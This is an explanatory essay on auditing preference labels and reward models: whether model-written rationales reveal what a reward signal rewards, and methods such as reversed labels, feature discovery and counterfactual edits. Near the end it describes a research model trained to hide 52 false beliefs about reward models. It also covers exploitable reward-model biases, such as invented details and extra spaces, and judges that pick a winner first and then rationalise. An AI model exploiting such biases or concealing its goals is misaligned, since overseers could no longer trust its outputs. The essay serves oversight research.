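Since each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, a broad reason earns little credit. Suppose annotators preferred Response A in the Mars pair because B miscounts the moons, B adds details that nobody requested, and A names both moons. If the judge's reason is "A is accurate, direct and complete", it touches on all three but can earn only partial credit for one, because the grader's instructions treat vague criticism as a miss.

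The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 0.4 of the human reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. On the request for short advertisements, o3 matched three of the four human reasons and o3-mini matched none. One of the three was a fault in the winning response, which left out the idea of playing in advance. A label-conditioned reference that highlights what supports the verdict might well omit such a fault.

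The choice of grader seems to matter little. Scores from a relatively weak Qwen model and from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 were nearly identical across judges (R² = 0.983). Gemini 3 Pro ranked among the strongest judges, with GPT-5 and o3, even though neither grader is a Gemini model. So its strong results in *R-Align* are probably not just an effect of grading itself, although the size of its lead might be.

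A score of 0.4 is hard to judge because there is no human score to compare it with. Each list of reasons pools the comments of several annotators, and any one of them might recover only part of it. In a published example, a user insists that a minister admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher, and the three annotators' comments yield three reasons for preferring one reply to the other. As printed, the third annotator's comment gives only one of these reasons, that no source supports a claim in the losing reply, so that annotator would score about a third. The Qwen team concludes from the low scores that current models can't stand in for people. That may be true, but showing it would require scoring a new group of annotators in the same way.

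#### Training on the human reasons

The Qwen team also trained judges on these reasons. The reward multiplies the outcome (1 or 0) by average precision, which is higher when the judge puts the matching reasons near the top of its list. If annotators gave four reasons and the judge matches two of them, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42, when the matches are first and third on its list, and (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16, when they are fourth and fifth.

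| Judge | Consistency on HelpSteer3 | Consistency on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Outcome-only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Outcome and human reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

This result agrees with the pattern for Qwen3-14B in *R-Align* despite different references and a different grader, so label-conditioned text is less likely to have produced that pattern. But the gain from 25% to 37% came on the same kind of data as the training set. On creative writing, with different annotators, training on reasons added only 1.4 points to the untrained judge's score and mainly prevented the decline that outcome-only training caused. The judge may have learned which faults HelpSteer3 annotators tend to mention, and that knowledge may not carry over to fiction.

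After outcome-only training, 62% of the reasons praised one response without comparing it to the other, up from 18%. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. With human reasons in the reward, the share was 0.05%. Rewarding the reasons alone led the judge to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

The better reasons also helped in policy training. A policy trained with the new judge scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the outcome-only judge. On the hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

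Few datasets contain human reasons, however, so Lai and colleagues turned to Gemini 3 Pro. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the shortage differently. The researchers use the available human critiques to train a model that predicts the reward a judge's critique of a pair would earn, then apply it to pairs without human critiques. A correct verdict earns 1 plus a capped bonus for the critique, and a wrong verdict earns no bonus. This removes the need to invent a reason for every label, but the bonus still depends on how well the model's predictions generalize to new kinds of pairs.

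### When the annotators gave their reasons

Human annotators made the choice, so their reasons seem like the natural standard, but they may have written those reasons after choosing, as a verdict-first judge does. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by Wang and colleagues, includes the instructions its annotators followed. Annotators first rated each response on five scales, such as correctness and clarity, and then ranked the two. After that, the instructions list the written parts, which are 50 to 250 words on how helpful each response was and one or two sentences "to justify your preference ranking". That justification had to open with the verdict, in the form "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". The creative-writing annotators in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also filled in their overall judgment before their rationale.

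The instructions may also have influenced which reasons people were willing to give. They put helpfulness and correctness first and allow a preference based on length only when the responses tie on everything else. An annotator who skimmed the Mars pair and liked the longer answer would know that "it is longer" was a weak justification and might write that B is more complete, which would be hard to distinguish from the label-conditioned rationale. The instructions didn't keep such reasons out, though, since 31.2% of the justifications contain words about length or detail, such as "concise" or "thorough".

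These human reasons still have an advantage over a hinted model's. The annotators could look up facts and were not allowed to use language models, so someone who found the miscount before choosing could report it afterwards. Before ranking the responses, annotators also rated each one and ticked boxes for particular faults, including "Contains incorrect information" and "Key information is missing". They might already have had a favourite, but ticking the boxes didn't require them to compare responses or defend a choice. The ticked faults would be a cruder answer key for grading judges than the written reasons, but they depend less on the verdict.

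## Can these rationales show what a reward signal rewards?

Auditors might also use rationales to find out what a set of labels will teach a model. Clifford, Amir and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) that each preference pair records a choice but not the reasons for it. Putting a readable reason beside every label seems to solve this. An auditor could search 100,000 rationales for words like "thorough" and "polite", count the matches, and learn that the labels favour long or courteous answers before anyone trains a model on them. The auditor wouldn't need access to a model's weights, and people with no technical training could check the results.

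Language models have also learned a lot about why people choose things. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes early in the alphabet, and a language model asked to explain the choice can make the same guess. The Bradley–Terry formula, by contrast, treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause.

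A reward model can learn to reward something that no sensible person wanted. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports that Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time, often scores a response higher when someone adds extra spaces between the words. An explainer with common sense is unlikely to suggest that a response won because of its extra spaces.

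### How far one rationale should move an auditor

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether length decided a particular label, and the rationale praises the winner as thorough. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the explainer says so when length decided the label and how often it says so when length didn't:

likelihood ratio = P(cites thoroughness | length decided) / P(cites thoroughness | something else decided)

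odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% probability, or odds of 1 to 1, that length decided a case. If the explainer cites thoroughness in 80% of the cases that length decided and 60% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 1.33, and a rationale citing thoroughness should raise the auditor's probability to 57%. Reaching 90% would take a ratio of 9, so the explainer would have to cite thoroughness in only about 9% of the other cases.

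An explainer that argues equally well for a reversed label gives the auditor no evidence about what the reward signal rewards. Suppose a tester takes pairs in which the shorter response won and tells the explainer that the longer one won. The tester set these labels, so length can't have decided them. If the explainer still cites thoroughness 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 80/80, and the auditor's estimate stays at 50%.

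An outside explainer sees only the pair and its label, so it can do better than this only by picking up clues from them. To see how the 80% and 60% might arise, suppose the winner is much longer in 80% of the pairs that length decided and in 40% of the rest. Suppose also that the explainer cites thoroughness in 90% of pairs with a much longer winner and in 40% of the others. It then cites thoroughness in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of the pairs that length decided, and in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 60% of the rest.

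An auditor who counted the words would learn more. Finding that the winner is much longer has a likelihood ratio of 80/40, or 2, which raises the auditor's probability from 50% to 67%. Reading the rationale after that adds nothing, because the explainer worked from the same pair of responses.

Counting citations across the whole dataset has a similar problem. Suppose the explainer cites thoroughness in 80% of its rationales when length decided the label and in 60% when it didn't. If length decided half of the labels, the explainer would cite thoroughness in 70% of its rationales overall. An explainer with rates of 90% and 70% would also reach 70% if length had decided none of the labels. The auditor can't interpret the count without knowing the explainer's rates, and measuring those requires labels whose causes are already known.

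### Principles that predict unseen labels

Rationales become more useful when they have to predict something. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with label-conditioned text. They show a language model a pair and its label and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They then test these proposals:

1. They group similar principles and keep one from each group.
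2. A language model applies each principle to the training pairs and votes for one response, the other, or neither.
3. They discard principles that don't help to recover the labels, or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.
4. They give the top principles, which they call a constitution, to a language-model judge and count how often its verdicts match the labels on new pairs.

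The main test on human labels used 648 pairs from AlpacaEval, each labelled by four people. A language model already agrees with most of these labels, so a constitution has little to add, and GPT-4o did slightly worse with one than without. The researchers then reversed all the labels, extracted a constitution from 65 of the reversed pairs, and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels with the constitution and 27% without it. When they used 324 pairs for each step, the figures were 61% and 34%.

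When the goal is to find out what a reward signal rewards, an explanation should follow the labels even when they are reversed. A single rationale for a reversed label shows only that the explainer can defend that label. But if principles drawn from some reversed labels predict others, they must have captured a pattern in those labels.

Testing the proposals seems to account for much of the method's performance. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the testing and filtering steps, performance fell on every dataset they tried, and on reversed labels the judge did no better than guessing. The untested proposals were therefore least useful where the labels contradicted what a language model would predict, which is where an auditor most needs help.

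The researchers also searched for biases by testing 400 candidate principles on 1,000 pairs, picking out by hand the ones that looked like biases, and applying those to about 13,000 pairs. Choosing the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the Chatbot Arena labels where the principle applied, 57.7% of those in PRISM, and 52.2% of those in AlpacaEval. The researchers describe the first two datasets as strongly favouring length, but 57% is only 7 points above chance. Choosing the response with a numbered list matched 62% to 73% of the labels where that principle applied, but it applied to only 12% to 46% of the pairs.

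Predicting labels accurately can't separate causes that usually occur together. If annotators favour long answers, the principle "select the response that gives more context" would predict their labels quite well, even if none of them cared about context, because longer answers usually give more of it. Findeis and colleagues say that they don't show causality and that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well.

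#### The judge fills in the gaps

Clifford, Findeis and colleagues ran the method on three datasets with six sets of models. On average, a judge with a constitution matched 64.5% of the held-out labels, and a simple majority vote over the principles matched 60.7%. The two methods agreed on only 73.4% of pairs. Methods with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on about 53%, so the shared principles and votes do constrain the verdict. But a list of principles doesn't specify which one takes priority when they conflict, so that depends on the judge.

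The meaning of a principle also depends on the model that reads it. When different models applied the same principle to the same pair, they voted the same way 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% for repeated votes by the same model. Rewriting weak principles using counterexamples raised the judge's agreement with the majority vote to 78.4%, but its accuracy by only about a point.

An auditor shown a constitution that "explains 65% of the labels" should therefore ask how many labels the same judge matches without it. On AlpacaEval's original labels, the judge would match about as many without the constitution.

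### Features found without asking for reasons

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) first identifies how the responses in a dataset tend to differ, then checks which differences predict the winner, without asking a model to explain any label.

They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks complicated data into a few simple parts, learns to describe each difference with about four features from a list of 32. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if its votes don't track the feature's strength. The labels come in only at the end:

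P(first response wins) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature the first response has than the second, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The fitted value of β shows whether the feature predicts the winner after accounting for length.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the features they found, with the change in a response's chance of winning:

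| Dataset | Feature | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

An auditor could easily misread such a list, as the last row shows. Hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result, because three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The annotators were probably penalizing that irrelevance, but a reward model trained on their labels could learn to penalize sustainability even where it is relevant.

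The features predicted the winner with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data reached 0.766, so the features miss about a third of its improvement over guessing. The method would also miss the error in the Mars pair, because the researchers would have removed a question about the number of moons. They doubt that their numerical representations capture correctness.

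They also compared the features with explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written. A language-model judge found that at least one of a pair's active features matched the annotator's explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The gap is real, but the 33.3% also shows how easily a short, general reason matches a feature that isn't active in the pair.

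Movva and colleagues got the strongest result by changing the data. They took the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winners and losers, and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected by chance, to 46.2%, without measurable damage to its other abilities. So training on the original labels had led the reward model to prefer unsafe answers, which counting rationales could not have established.

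Wojtowicz and colleagues ask a language model for reasons to choose each option, without telling it which one people chose. They condense these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "private" versus "public" for moral dilemmas, then use people's choices to estimate how much each dimension matters. In two preregistered experiments with about 450 participants each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, restricting a preference model to these dimensions helped it predict choices it hadn't seen. Letting participants correct what the model had inferred about them could improve the model further.

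Because the two steps are separate, the model proposing the reasons never has to justify a winner. But the method may work less well on preference pairs. Its dimensions captured 14% to 17% of the variation among options in moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% among language-model responses, and neither experiment used such responses.

### Editing the feature and scoring again

With access to the reward model, a tester can change the feature a rationale cites and see whether the score changes. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) separates edits that reverse the model's preference, called counterfactuals, from those that don't, called semifactuals. Suppose a reward model prefers Response B in the Mars pair, and a rationale cites its orbits and dates as the reason. If B scores below A after the tester deletes them, those details affected the preference.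 If B still wins, they weren't necessary, and the model may just prefer a full sentence.

A language model usually makes the edits, and it rarely changes only one thing, since it may also fix the grammar or smooth the style. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. Suppose length is worth 0.7 points to a reward model, and the polish from any rewrite is worth 0.5. A long response scores 2.0. The shortened version scores 2.0 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.8, so length seems to be worth only 0.2. The same language model then lengthens the shortened version, and the result scores 2.5. Both rewritten versions have the polish, so the difference between their scores is the true 0.7. This assumes that the second rewrite adds no further polish.

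Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy rewrite each response in both directions, once to include a feature A and once to exclude it, and average the difference in reward r over prompts x and responses y:

bias strength = average of [ r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A) ]

They use rewriting models from three companies, so that the result is less likely to come from one model's habits. They also ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 which version is better, and count a feature as a bias only if the reward model favors it and Claude doesn't. They searched Skywork-V2-8B for biases across 20 topics and found 17 candidates, 10 of which held up on new prompts.

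In one follow-up test, a user asked about something that had never happened, and adding invented details to the response raised its score by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size gives the version with invented details a 93% chance of winning, but Claude preferred that version only 16% of the time.

#### How often the cited reason passes the test

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test directly to written explanations. An explainer model saw two responses and was told which one a reward model had scored higher, so its explanations were conditioned on the reward model's label. It named three behaviours that might account for the difference in score. For each behaviour, another model added it to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The behaviour passed if adding it raised the score and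 removing it lowered the score.

The table shows results in percent for three reward models on 300 pairs. GPT-4o explained the pairs without special training. The other explainers are three smaller models that the researchers trained with DPO on the outcomes of earlier edits, using behaviours that passed both edits as the preferred examples.

| Reward model | GPT-4o's explanations predict the preference | GPT-4o's pass both edits | Trained explainers' pass both edits |
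|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 74.6 | 35.6 | 44.4 to 48.4 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 79.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 to 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 76.9 | 38.1 | 42.9 to 45.3 |

GPT-4o's explanations were enough to recover the reward model's choice about three quarters of the time, but barely a third of the behaviours they cited passed both edits. Predicting a preference is much easier than finding its cause. Training helped, but more than half of the cited behaviours still failed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

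The pass rates are hard to interpret on their own. A behaviour can fail because the rewriting model made a poor edit, or because the behaviour matters only in combination with something else. It can also pass by luck, since an edit that changed the score at random would move it in the right direction half the time. An auditor would want to compare these rates with results from the same test on behaviours that nobody had cited.

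He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the reward models. They picked out six dubious preferences of RM-Mistral-7B, such as padding and restating the user's words, added these features to losing responses, and trained the model to keep rejecting those responses. Its accuracy on a benchmark of attempts to exploit reward models rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations added about 2.5 points. They added 3.1 and 0.4 points for the other two reward models.

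### Labels, reward model and policy

Rationales for preference labels are, at best, evidence about the labels. The reward model trained on those labels also depends on the language model it started from, so an auditor who understood every label could still be wrong about the reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models and concluded that they inherit representations from their base models that shape what they reward.

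In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five strong reward models and found that they still had known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite efforts to remove them. They also found newer problems, such as a bias toward the style of particular models.

The policy may not pick up the reward model's biases. A policy that never produces triple spaces never earns a reward for them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy acknowledge that some of the biases they found may not matter because they are too far from what a language model normally writes. They still think the biases are worth knowing, because it is hard to predict which ones will emerge in training.

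Studying the policy requires other tools. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that fine-tuning has made a model more likely to produce. It tested this on a model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Words such as "iron", "population" and "poetry" pointed to particular beliefs, and "AI" pointed to their common theme. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a replication of this kind of model so that others can test their auditing methods on it.

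The case also shows why auditing the labels or the reward model isn't enough. The model's beliefs were false, so neither testing a real reward model nor explaining the preference labels would have revealed those beliefs.

| What the auditor examines | What can provide evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Predicting held-out labels, or fitting them to features found without the labels | The annotators' real reasons, and what a model will learn from the labels |
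| Reward model | Editing one feature and scoring again | Whether a policy will produce that feature |
| Policy | Comparing the model before and after training | Which labels or rewards caused the change |

### Cheap guesses

Developers can reply that rationales are useful as hypotheses for an auditor to test, even if they aren't evidence. A language model can easily supply thousands of them. If about 36% of GPT-4o's suggestions pass both of the edits in *RewardExplainer*, 900 suggestions should yield about 320 that are worth a closer look, and testing each suggestion takes only two rewrites and two new scores. That pass rate is very good for hypotheses, though it would be far too low for findings.

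A wrong guess about what a reward model rewards can still lead to a correct one. In the search that found the triple spaces, a language model saw sample responses and their scores and wrongly suggested that the reward model favored spelling mistakes. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy then had another model propose variations. The next suggestion, repeated words, did even worse, but a later one, extra spaces between words, raised the scores.

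The main weakness of this approach is that the guesses can miss features. A model can't suggest a feature that none of its examples contain, and it may not suggest one that seems absurd or embarrassing. Movva and colleagues report that their method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI. Some were ones that Inverse Constitutional AI missed, including the preference for unsafe answers in LMArena votes. It may have missed that preference because a language model asked to justify such a vote might call the winning answer direct or helpful instead, but their comparison doesn't test this explanation. An auditor who relies on rationales for hypotheses should therefore also use a method that doesn't ask a model for reasons.

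### What an auditor should ask for

A file of rationales is hard to judge without a record of how the developer produced it. The record for a set of 1,000 pairs might look like this, with invented entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Did the writer see the label? | Yes, for every pair |
| Exact prompt | "Response B is preferred. Explain why in two sentences. Do not mention that you were told." |
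| Discarded rationales | 280, saved in a separate file |
| Reversed-label result | When the longer response is marked as the winner, the rationale cites thoroughness 78% of the time with the annotators' labels and 76% with reversed ones |
| Intervention result | Cutting the extra detail lowered the reward model's score in 55% of pairs, and an unrelated edit of similar size lowered it in 52% |

Given these results, the auditor should give almost no weight to the rationales' praise of thoroughness. The explainer cites thoroughness nearly as often when nobody chose the longer response, and cutting detail changes the reward model's score about as much as an irrelevant edit does.

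The prompt can put reasons into the text. The prompt behind the golden judgments in *R-Align* includes an instruction to fall back on tone, brevity or formatting, so an auditor who hadn't read it might conclude that the annotators cared about formatting. The invented record's instruction not to mention the label makes label-conditioned text look label-blind.

The discarded rationales may be the most useful part of the record, because they include any that contradict the label. If the explaining model had written that Response B gives Mars one moon too many, that rationale would be among the 280 discarded.
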